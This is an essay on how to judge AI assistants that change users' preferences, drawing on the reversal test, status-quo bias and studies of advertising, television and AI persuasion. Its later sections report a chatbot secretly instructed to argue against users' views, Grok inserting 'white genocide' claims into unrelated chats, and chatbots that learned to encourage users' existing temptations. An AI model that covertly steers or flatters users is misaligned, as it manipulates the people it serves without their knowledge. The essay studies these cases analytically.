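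With a list of that kind, an authority only has to find the design, without asking what anyone would otherwise have done. The directive already has such a list for commercial practices in general, and the proposal would let the Commission extend the part about digital designs without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but think it should cover the whole list, including offline practices. They also point out that the proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. That would matter a good deal for a video app, since most of what a recommender gets people to do is keep watching.

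### When the zero point starts to count

Using drift only to measure influence can still give it some priority in practice, even if nobody claims that drift is good, because people usually measure influence in order to act on the result. Suppose a regulator reviews every assistant that moves its users a long way from where they would have drifted. A company whose assistant does so must pay for lawyers and evidence and accept delays, while a company whose assistant leaves people on their existing course avoids all of this. The designer of the assistant that tells village girls about scholarships might drop that feature to avoid the review, even though she could win her case.

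Changes that match the baseline also go unnoticed. Imagine 100 assistants and a regulator with time to examine 20, who picks the 20 with the largest induced shifts and finds that 10 of them are harmful. Suppose another 10 harmful ones are among the remaining 80, because they deceived people into changes that advertising would have caused anyway. The regulator has caught half of the harmful assistants and has no sign that the other half exist. If it instead spent 8 of its 20 reviews on assistants chosen at random from the 80, it would expect to find one of the hidden cases and miss four of the obvious ones. It would catch fewer harmful assistants in any single year, but without other evidence, random reviews are its only way to learn that the hidden cases exist. Acting on complaints about deception would probably find them with less effort.

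Defenders of the view can reply that a presumption is much weaker than a verdict. A criminal court presumes that a defendant is innocent without believing that most defendants are. The presumption determines who has to produce evidence and what happens if nobody produces enough. Similarly, it is reasonable to ask a company to explain a large shift, whatever the merits of drift, because the company caused the shift and holds the records that would show how.

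This reply works, but its defenders may not want to accept everything that follows from it. The same reasons apply to a bookmaker, who also causes changes and holds records. They also apply to Assistant B, whose induced shift is 0, if there is any sign that B did the persuading.

The reply also depends on evidence being available. If a company can show fairly easily why its users changed, a presumption against large shifts only adds some paperwork. But a real platform has no record of what people would have wanted without it, and even in Carroll's simulation, some of the scores based on estimated preferences differed considerably from the true ones. When neither side can prove much, the presumption decides most cases, and being able to rebut it in principle helps the company little.

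A penalty during training leaves even less room for rebuttal, because it applies to every departure and nobody considers the reasons for the departure. Carroll's 2022 method could in theory accommodate exceptions, since designers can add to an incomplete list of safe shifts. But adding a shift to the list doesn't reduce its penalty, because the objective adds up the distances from everything on the list. Suppose a gambler starts at 4 on the ten-point scale, would have drifted to 7, and has asked an assistant to bring him down to 2. Using plain distances, his requested preference is 2 points from where he started and 5 from where he would have drifted, a total of 7. If reviewers approve the 2 and add it to the list, its distance from itself is 0, so the total is still 7. The approval would have its full effect only if the designers penalized just the distance from the *nearest* safe shift.

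The two EU laws give the baseline less priority than that. The authority cannot fine anyone merely for changing what people decide, because it must also establish the other conditions.

### What should count as evidence

A request made beforehand is probably the best evidence in favour of a large shift. If a man asked an assistant to help him gamble less, knew roughly how it would do so and could stop at any time, the assistant's −5 is largely a change he chose. His request also came before the influence it is supposed to justify. This is less reassuring if he had already used the assistant for years, since the assistant may have influenced the request.

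Approval after the change counts for less, because a successful manipulator can produce it. The converted Bob is delighted with his conspiracy videos, but his approval would count for more if he had gone without the system for a few months and somebody had told him accurately how it had influenced him. The Commission's idea of an informed decision already includes understanding how an AI system might affect one's own behaviour. High engagement and good ratings should count for very little, because a system would earn them by changing people to suit itself.

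A designer might also show that betting adverts led to the 7, which removes one reason for wanting the man to end up there. The designer can use this evidence to answer a complaint about where he ended up, but it doesn't show that the designer's methods were honest.

The presumption that a shift of 0 is harmless also needs to be open to rebuttal. Evidence of a deceptive technique should be enough to open a case, whatever the size of the shift. A reviewer should also open a case if there is evidence that the company running the assistant sold the advertising that people would otherwise have followed, or that users who stayed on their expected course were coming to serious harm. The company may not be responsible for that harm, but the reviewer would have to investigate to find out.

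How much evidence to demand should depend on what is at stake. The Commission lists severity, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, duration and reversibility as factors in judging whether a harm is significant. The same factors would suit a review of preference change. A short explanation could reasonably be enough for a music app that turns a million adults towards jazz, since they can go back to what they liked before. An assistant that makes teenagers keener on betting should require much more evidence, even if its makers can show that the teenagers were already heading that way.

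## Whether favouring unassisted drift is status-quo bias

A regulator who makes companies explain large departures from unassisted drift, but makes nobody explain the drift itself, favours what would happen by default. That may be sensible, or it may be status-quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines this bias as an "inappropriate (irrational)" preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. People often have good reasons to prefer the status quo, so a critic who alleges this bias has to show that those who favour drift have no such reason.

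### An inherited portfolio

The evidence that people are prone to this bias comes largely from experiments in which researchers vary only which option is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students. One question asked them to invest an imagined inheritance from a great-uncle in shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some read that they had inherited money, while others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments and that switching would cost next to nothing. Each student saw only one version.

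Of the students who inherited money, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% among students whose great-uncle had already bought the bonds and 21% among those whose great-uncle had bought something else. The groups were small (only 19 students inherited the bonds), but students also chose each of the other three investments more often when it was already in place than when another one was. *Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. It found strong support for the effect in three, including the investment question, but not in a question about the colour of a car.

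Another of the 1988 questions concerned a quantity, which makes it more like a preference that can rise or fall. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and nearby farms, and all had the same information about what each needed. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, the students gave it 153,000 on average. When the previous figure was 300,000, they gave it an average of 200,000. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a predecessor's decision is weak evidence of what works.

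None of these students was judging how other people's preferences should change. The experiments make it plausible that a reviewer would favour a default for no good reason, but they can't show that defenders of drift do.

### Would less change be better?

Bostrom and Ord propose a *reversal test* for detecting status-quo bias in judgments about consequences. If someone thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall, they should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad overall, they need to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

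"The Reversal Test", by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, uses the example of a safe and affordable treatment that raises human intelligence. Many people expect bad results from it, such as more boredom or deadlier weapons, but hardly any of them would want a treatment that lowered intelligence. Their position therefore implies that people are now about as intelligent as it is good for them to be. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because usually only a few of the many possible levels of a quantity are the best ones.

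Failing the test only shifts the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord accept that some preferences for the status quo pass. For example, making everyone four inches taller might bring no benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles, so a person could reasonably oppose both an increase and a decrease in height. Clarke (2016) thinks the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

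Suppose someone thinks it would be bad for AI systems to make people's preferences change either more or less than they do now. The present amount of change must then be about right, and somebody should be able to say why. But that amount depends on how much companies can afford to spend on advertising, how often people move house and what is on television, and nobody arranged these things to produce the right amount of change.

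The direction of change raises the same difficulty. Betting adverts would move the gambler from 4 to 7, but one assistant might leave him at 8 and another at 6. On the priority view, both outcomes need defending because they differ from unassisted drift, by +1 and −1. If both really would be worse than 7, there should be something good about 7 in particular. But he is heading for 7 because bookmakers bought a certain number of adverts. If they had bought fewer, he might have been heading for 6 with the same debts, friends and character, and a reviewer who gives drift priority would have presumed 6 acceptable and treated 7 as the departure.

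Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, offers a rule of thumb. If a person would stop preferring an outcome on learning that it was not the status quo, that is good evidence of status-quo bias. A reviewer whose preferred outcome falls from 7 to 6 when bookmakers cut their spending meets that description.

Most people would instead say that 8 is worse than 7 and that 6 is better. They pass the test because they want the quantity to move in one direction. But they are judging the outcome by what gambling does to the man, so they no longer give drift priority.

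Some defenders of drift think a company should not steer its users, whether or not 7 is a good place for this user to be. Bostrom and Ord leave open that an action may be wrong whatever its consequences, so their test doesn't refute this view, but it can expose an inconsistency. They discuss people who object to parents gaining more control over what their children will be like, and ask whether these people would want parents to have less. The philosopher Michael Sandel seems to want that, so his view may be consistent. Similarly, we can ask someone who objects to AI companies gaining power over what people want whether advertisers should have less of it. Saying yes is consistent, but anyone who does is no longer defending the drift that people have now.

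### The status quo is a path

In the intelligence example, the status quo is a fixed level, whereas unassisted drift is a path, so defending it may mean defending a great deal of change. Bostrom and Ord distinguish two meanings of "status quo", the current value of a quantity and whatever results if nobody intervenes. For the gambler, the current value is 4 and the result without intervention is 7.

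This weakens one part of the charge. In the experiments, people preferred to keep what they already had, and one common explanation is that losses matter more to people than gains of the same size. The man doesn't have his 7 yet, and letting him drift means giving up the 4. If defenders of drift are making a mistake, it may be closer to *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer a greater harm from inaction to a smaller harm from action. But the two biases overlap, and Nebel allows that status-quo bias can also favour what a person expects to happen.

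The charge of status-quo bias is also stronger in one respect against favouring a path than against favouring a fixed state. Someone defending a fixed state has to explain why one value is best, while someone defending a path has to explain why 4 was best in January and 7 is best in June. Sometimes the best value does change. A child's wish for independence grows between the ages of ten and twenty, and so does the ability to use it well. Nothing similar happens to the gambler, whose income and knowledge of the odds are the same in June as in January.

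A defender of unassisted drift can make the weaker claim that every point on the path is acceptable, without saying that any is best. But if 7 is merely acceptable, 6 probably is too, and it is then hard to see why an assistant's leaving him at 6 would need justifying.

People have been getting taller, and Bostrom and Ord would let this trend continue. They think it is worth celebrating because it comes with better nutrition and because stopping it would carry medical risks. Neither reason is that the trend would have continued by itself.

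### The double reversal test

Someone might oppose a change in either direction only because the transition itself has drawbacks. To deal with this, Bostrom and Ord devised a *double reversal test*. In their story, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy will permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, so surely they should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to add fresh poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy when there was no poison, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that taking it then would have been good too.

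The test is for someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease some quantity. They first imagine that a natural factor is likely to change the quantity, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to keep it the same. If so, they then imagine that the factor is about to disappear, and ask whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If not, there is a strong but not conclusive case that the intervention would have been good even without the factor.

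The gambler's case has the same form, with adverts in place of the poison. Suppose an assistant teaches him how bookmakers set their odds, and what he learns permanently lowers his wish to gamble by 3 points.

| Wish to gamble | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts running | 7 | 4 |
| Adverts gone | 4 | 1 |

While the adverts run, the lesson keeps him at 4. The government then bans the adverts, their effect wears off, and he is about to drop to 1. Few people would send him betting tips to keep him at 4. Anyone who would not, and who approved of the lesson while the adverts were running, has reason to think the lesson would have been good for him even if he had never seen an advert.

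A reviewer who treats starting preferences as the standard does badly here, because that standard favours the betting tips. Someone who gives priority to unassisted drift can avoid the second step of the test by rejecting the lesson at the outset, since the man was heading for 7 and the lesson took him off that course. But the same answer in the original story would mean refusing the therapy and letting everyone suffer brain damage, because that would have happened by default.

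On the weaker version of priority, the lesson needed a defence and had a good one, since gambling was going to cost the man money he couldn't spare. This is a much more sensible answer. But the defence appeals to the effects of gambling, so it may also justify moving him from 4 to 1. Drift then determined only who had to give reasons first.

### Costs, risks and ignorance

Bostrom and Ord expect some people to answer the challenge with reasons for leaving a quantity alone, such as transition costs. The metric system might suit the United States better than its present units, but switching might still not be worth the disruption. Changing what a person wants is disruptive too. A woman who loses interest in cycling is left with an expensive bicycle and friends she only saw on rides. But drift also changes what a person wants, so transition costs count against it as well. If adverts would take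 the gambler from 4 to 7, transition costs favour the assistant that keeps him at 4.

Transition costs are a reason to favour unassisted drift only where other people are changing as well. If all of a teenager's friends are giving up football for music, an assistant that keeps her keen on football may leave her with nobody to play with. In other cases, transition costs are a reason for caution about large or fast change from any source.

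Mistakes about preferences can also be unusually hard to undo, because the person who has changed no longer wants to change back. Bob, once converted to conspiracy theories, doesn't want to give them up. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can justify leaving things alone, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of improving a user's life by 1 unit and a 10% chance of making it permanently worse by 20 units. On average the user loses 1.1 units, so the company should not release it. The same calculation would count against an advertising campaign with the same odds. The risk of irreversible change is therefore no special reason to protect drift, which can also be irreversible, as when a man slides into an addiction that an assistant might have prevented.

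A somewhat stronger reason to favour unassisted drift is that people rarely know everything an existing influence does for them. A sister who teases a woman about each new enthusiasm may be stopping her from spending her savings on hobbies that last a month. If the woman starts confiding in an assistant instead, she could lose that check before anyone notices it was useful. Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that the inclination to keep things as they are probably has some lasting adaptive value.

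Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument from evolution and accept it for some traits. The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because natural selection would have removed hearts that were badly out of proportion. But the sweet tooth, which helped people when food was scarce, now contributes to obesity and diabetes. The argument works only if something has corrected errors for long enough, under conditions like today's, and in a direction that is good for people. Friendship and family life may roughly qualify. Betting offers sent to phones during football matches are too recent, and they are kept or changed according to whether they make money. So ignorance is a reason to be careful about displacing old influences. It supports only the part of drift that comes from those influences, and is also a reason to be wary of powerful new ones, whether or not they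 use AI.

### Keeping what is valuable

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. His argument doesn't depend on cost, risk or ignorance. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. Cohen adds that people must accept some things as given. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, report his example of All Souls College in Oxford. He opposed changing the college to promote research better if the change would destroy its identity.

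Cohen's argument could give a woman who loves the cello a reason to keep that love, even if another hobby would suit her slightly better. If, without any AI, she would gradually abandon the cello for a phone game that her colleagues play, his argument counts against the drift and in favour of an assistant that reminds her to practise.

A defender of drift might try to extend the argument to preferences people will have in the future. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader explains that Cohen's "existing" things include future ones. But on Bader's reading, a future thing counts only if it will exist whichever available option people choose. Whether the gambler's wish reaches 7 depends on whether an assistant steps in, so the 7 doesn't count. A more admirable preference wouldn't count either, if an assistant could prevent it. The extension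 therefore fails in the cases where a designer must decide whether an assistant should step in.

Bader also points out that once a replacement is in place, it exists too. If a recommender gave the woman her love of the cello two years ago, that love is now an existing thing of value. Pugh and colleagues would add that a long shared history strengthens the reason to keep something, so she might have more reason to keep a love of the cello that she learned from her grandfather. But ten years of playing in an orchestra would also give her a history with the instrument, whoever or whatever introduced her to it.

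The idea of accepting some things as given comes closer to defending drift, because it is an objection to shaping people at all. The objection also applies to bookmakers, who shape people on purpose. Cohen thought that justice always overrides the conservative bias, so his view gives little support for leaving a girl's ambitions as an unjust village has shaped them.

Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view limits how people should make changes but doesn't rule changes out. A college can install electricity in a week and keep its character, but a glass tower in its main quad would be an intrusion however slowly it was built. Speed therefore matters less than whether a change continues the history of the thing being changed. Applied to preferences, this would favour an interest in jazz that grows out of someone's love of blues over one that a feed or an advertising campaign has pushed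 on them, even if the campaign took years.

Nebel builds on Cohen to argue that status-quo bias is sometimes fully rational. He uses the term for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the tendency is a mistake. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage an existing way of life that has value. This reason passes the reversal test, although the benefits of a change may outweigh it. A village with a good choir could likewise object both to an AI assistant that made the singers so ambitious that they left for better choirs and to one that made them lose interest in singing.

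The villagers object because they want to keep their choir, and they would have the same reason to object if television were emptying the rehearsals. Nebel's defence therefore supports favouring drift only where drift preserves something worth having. He warns that people can use the principle as a rationalisation, and urges particular care where the status quo perpetuates injustice or harm.

Nebel also gives some support to Hayek's view that a want can be worth having wherever it came from. Even if a country originally chose to drive on the left by tossing a coin, it would be a fallacy to infer that it has no reason to do so today. But this does little to support normative priority, because whether a preference arose without AI is also a fact about its origin.

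### Whether a measurement can be biased

Using unassisted drift only to measure an assistant's influence isn't status-quo bias, because that bias is a kind of preference and the measurement expresses none. Recording that the assistant left the gambler at 4 when he would otherwise have been at 7 doesn't imply that 7 is better for him, or even acceptable.

The bias can still affect the people who read the result. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When participants read that one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When others read that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. The baseline is everyone dying in the first wording and nobody dying in the second. Credit card companies exploited the same effect when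 they lobbied to have the difference between cash and card prices called a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge", so that customers would see the higher price as normal.

A reviewer may therefore judge an assistant more harshly after reading that it "took 3 points off" the man's wish to gamble than after reading that it "kept him at 4", although both descriptions are true. Reporting both the shift from his starting preferences and the shift from unassisted drift would at least show the reviewer that the difference comes from the choice of baseline.

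## How strongly advertising, media, other people and AI move preferences

A reviewer can measure an assistant's effect against the preferences a person started with or against those they would have had without the assistant. If most adults want much the same things from one year to the next, both baselines give nearly the same answer, and the reviewer can use the starting preferences. The choice of baseline matters if advertisers, broadcasters and friends change people's preferences a lot, in which case an AI system's own contribution may be small by comparison.

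### Changed answers and changed minds

People often answer the same question differently on different days, even when nobody tries to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The 404 people in the analysis each completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, and six cases came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

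Inconsistency of this kind is easy to mistake for preference change. Suppose 100 people each have a fixed leaning but give the opposite answer 10% of the time, at random. If a researcher asks them twice, about 18 will give two different answers, although nobody's leaning has changed. A reviewer who asked once before an assistant's release and once after could wrongly conclude that the assistant had influenced these 18. Comparing large groups with and without the assistant still works, because both would contain about 18 such people per 100. But two answers from one person are very weak evidence of whether that person's preference changed.

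In the kidney study, people were less consistent on cases they found difficult and when they weighed more of the patients' features. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart matched slightly less closely. Many people came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to learn from the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they concede that choices alone can't distinguish the two.

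Two weeks is also too short to show whether a change lasts. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the General Social Survey, which asked the same American adults the same questions three times, about two years apart. Suppose a woman's support for a policy is 4 out of 10 in the first survey and 7 in the second. If something has changed her mind, her third answer should be near 7. If the 7 reflected a passing mood or a careless reply, her third answer should on average be no closer to 7 than to 4.

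Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, with data from 2006 to 2014. Most of the change they saw was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour and views on high-profile issues. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different method and analysed three groups of respondents separately, giving 536 sets of data. A model in which people have fixed leanings did best in 71% of these, and a model with lasting change in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home, showed lasting change in all three groups.

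Other sociologists think this understates how much adults change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six surveys that followed people for much longer, and cites growing evidence that attitudes shift after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. Vaisey and Kiley accept that their method can't estimate what proportion of people changed.

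Without AI, adults' social and political attitudes therefore probably change little on average over a few months. Vaisey and Kiley tested a model in which neither individuals' leanings nor the average answer changed over four years, and it fitted 83% of their data sets acceptably. A reviewer of a political chatbot could often use people's starting attitudes as the baseline and lose little accuracy. But the survey didn't cover preferences such as musical taste, which may change faster.

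Even settled attitudes are partly the result of earlier drift. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that survey researchers stopped asking. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that such changes come mostly from younger generations replacing older ones. If so, drift matters most while people are young, and an AI system that influences teenagers could have effects that a study of adults would miss.

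### What television advertising achieves

It is hard to measure how much advertising affects people, because companies advertise most where and when they expect people to buy. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) dealt with this by using chance differences in when and where American television adverts ran. Advertisers buy as much as 80% of airtime well in advance, often in bulk, so the exact week and city in which an advert runs are partly accidental. For 288 brands of packaged consumer goods, such as soft drinks, the researchers compared sales in the same shops when a brand had more or less advertising than usual, allowing for prices, seasons, national trends and rivals' adverts.

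On average, 10% more advertising raised a brand's sales by about 0.23%, including later purchases. The median increase was 0.14%, and for two thirds of brands the effect wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. More than 80% of the brands lost money on an additional week of adverts. Reviews of earlier research had put the average effect more than six times as high, perhaps partly because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Experiments from the 1980s, which showed different adverts to randomly chosen households, found that 10% more advertising raised sales of established products by about 0.5%.

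These studies measure purchases rather than preferences. An advert can raise sales just by reminding a shopper of a drink she already likes, or make someone want a car he never buys. The studies also measure the effect of only one brand's advertising at a time. If every soft drink company advertises, each may gain few sales from its rivals, while their adverts together may make people want soft drinks more. Hayek conceded this combined influence to Galbraith.

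Even so, Shapiro and colleagues give reason to doubt that ordinary adverts for familiar products change people's preferences much. The gambler whose wish to bet rises from 4 to 7 because of adverts is an invented case, and a bookmaker's campaign would have to be unusually effective to produce that change in the average viewer. A reviewer shouldn't assume that advertising caused a large change just because there was a lot of advertising.

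### Small families on television

Television programmes may influence people more than the adverts between them. In Brazil, births fell from 6.3 per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no population control policy. Over the same period, the Globo network and its hugely popular soap operas spread across the country. In 115 of these soap operas, broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

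*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) compared areas that received Globo's signal earlier with areas that received it later. Where the signal was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was lower by 6% of the average, about the same effect as two more years of education. The difference was 11% for women aged 35 to 44 and not significant for those under 25, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

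Governments had often granted broadcasting licences as political favours, so Globo probably didn't just expand into areas where families were already shrinking. The researchers also found no fall in births before the signal arrived. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after that year's characters, and the arrival of a rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect on births. This evidence suggests that the stories mattered, not just television itself. But the census had no questions about attitudes, so women may have come to want fewer children, or may already have wanted fewer and learned from television that other people lived that way.

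*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) includes a direct measure of a preference, whether women wanted their next child to be a boy. Jensen and Oster followed households in 180 places in India for three years, during which 21 villages got cable television for the first time. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to want a boy and less likely to find it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife.

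Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the original data, but found that cable had no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample. The result on violence also depended heavily on one question. Jensen and Oster had described it as being about unpaid dowry, but interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. The effect disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation. They also thought the study was too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

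The Brazilian evidence is stronger, although it reveals less about preferences. It shows that a single broadcaster can change something as important as family size across a whole country. If Brazilian women had used an AI system at the time, a reviewer judging that system would count this change as part of the drift that would have happened without it.

### Friends, strangers and canvassers

Friends' influence is harder to measure than television's because people choose friends who already resemble them. If two friends both love cycling, one may have persuaded the other, or they may have met at a cycling club. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that, on most of the questions they studied, changes in people's social circles cause lasting changes in attitude too rarely to detect, if at all. They found lasting change more often in behaviour that other people can see and encourage, such as going to church.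 So friends may influence what people do more than what they think, but a survey can't establish this if it doesn't assign people new friends.

Researchers can, however, randomly assign people to talk to a stranger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people had a typed conversation with either a human persuader or an AI system. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in these ratings minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

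| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

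The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People speak much faster than they type, so the AI might have a smaller lead over someone talking in person. Hackenburg and his co-authors also note that their persuaders were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

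In one experiment that measured behaviour, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Both kinds of influence faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people were offered a new chance to donate after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. We would expect this fading if adults mostly have settled leanings. The remaining 1.9 points are still notable because they came from a single conversation months earlier.

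### Chatbots and campaign adverts

In a study in *Nature*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary by the American think tank AEI. As a rough comparison, that was about four times the average effect of adverts that researchers had tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved people about 10 points.

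The comparison doesn't adjust for time. If the adverts lasted 30 seconds, the chatbot took about twelve times as long to have four times the effect. People also see adverts without choosing to, while the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for a study.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, which tested 19 AI models with 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, reports that extra training and the instructions given to a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or personalisation did. Greater persuasiveness also came with somewhat lower accuracy. These results weaken the argument that AI is a new kind of influence mainly because it can tailor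 its appeal to each person. A chatbot that gives everyone many factual claims, some of them wrong, may be nearly as persuasive as one that knows its user well.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

In all these experiments, participants were certain to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when such a conversation has to arise by itself. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive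 conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Their estimate for hidden persuasion was 1 point, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They compare the small effect of hidden persuasion to the effect of campaign adverts on how much people like a candidate.

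The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions. This explains only part of the result, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. A sentence or two about basic income in a conversation about household bills is probably much less persuasive than a discussion of the policy itself.

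Although the chatbot's instructions were restrained, its users rated it as slightly more biased than other users rated the ordinary version, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but would also risk losing users.

The experiment doesn't rule out stronger effects. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also train a model to persuade. The hidden campaign argued against what people already thought, whereas the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage what users were already tempted to do. Above all, the comparison group had a chatbot too, so the 0.034 excludes any effect both versions had, such as making people less inclined to ask their friends for advice.

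### Strength, reach and uniformity

AI systems have a clear advantage in moving preferences only in long typed conversations meant to persuade. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of more ordinary use had an effect about as small as that of campaign adverts. Neither result shows how AI compares with a close friend or years of television. Most of the experiments also concern political opinions, and a wish to gamble or a love of cycling might respond very differently.

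A strong effect matters more for a population when more people experience it. If conversations moved 5% of voters by an average of 21 points, the average across all voters would move by about 1 point. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for advice on how to vote. People who ask are likely to be more interested in politics than most, and harder to persuade.

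AI's reach is large but not unprecedented. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, while a typical Globo soap opera had 60 to 80 million viewers, all watching the same story. Unlike a soap opera, a chatbot can argue back, and its owner can change what it tells everyone overnight. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That change was easy to spot, but Velez and his co-authors think outsiders could also detect subtler campaigns by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

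In Brazil, television stories seem to have had large effects on viewers who had many other influences in their lives. This is also evidence against assuming that competing influences will balance out.

AI might also make people's preferences more alike without changing the average. Suppose half the people in a town rate jazz at 8 out of 10 and the other half at 2. If an assistant brought everyone to 5, the average shift would be 0, but nobody in the town would love or hate jazz anymore. A reviewer would notice this only by comparing the spread of tastes with and without the assistant.

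Sandra Matz, a professor at Columbia Business School, thinks chatbots are already making people's choices more alike. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, she argues that when people ask for a film or a colour for their walls, chatbots recommend what is most likely, and so tend towards the average. The concern is plausible, but many people could pick the same film because a chatbot suggested it without their tastes becoming more alike. To show that tastes are converging, researchers would have to find that people still wanted more similar things when they chose without the chatbot.

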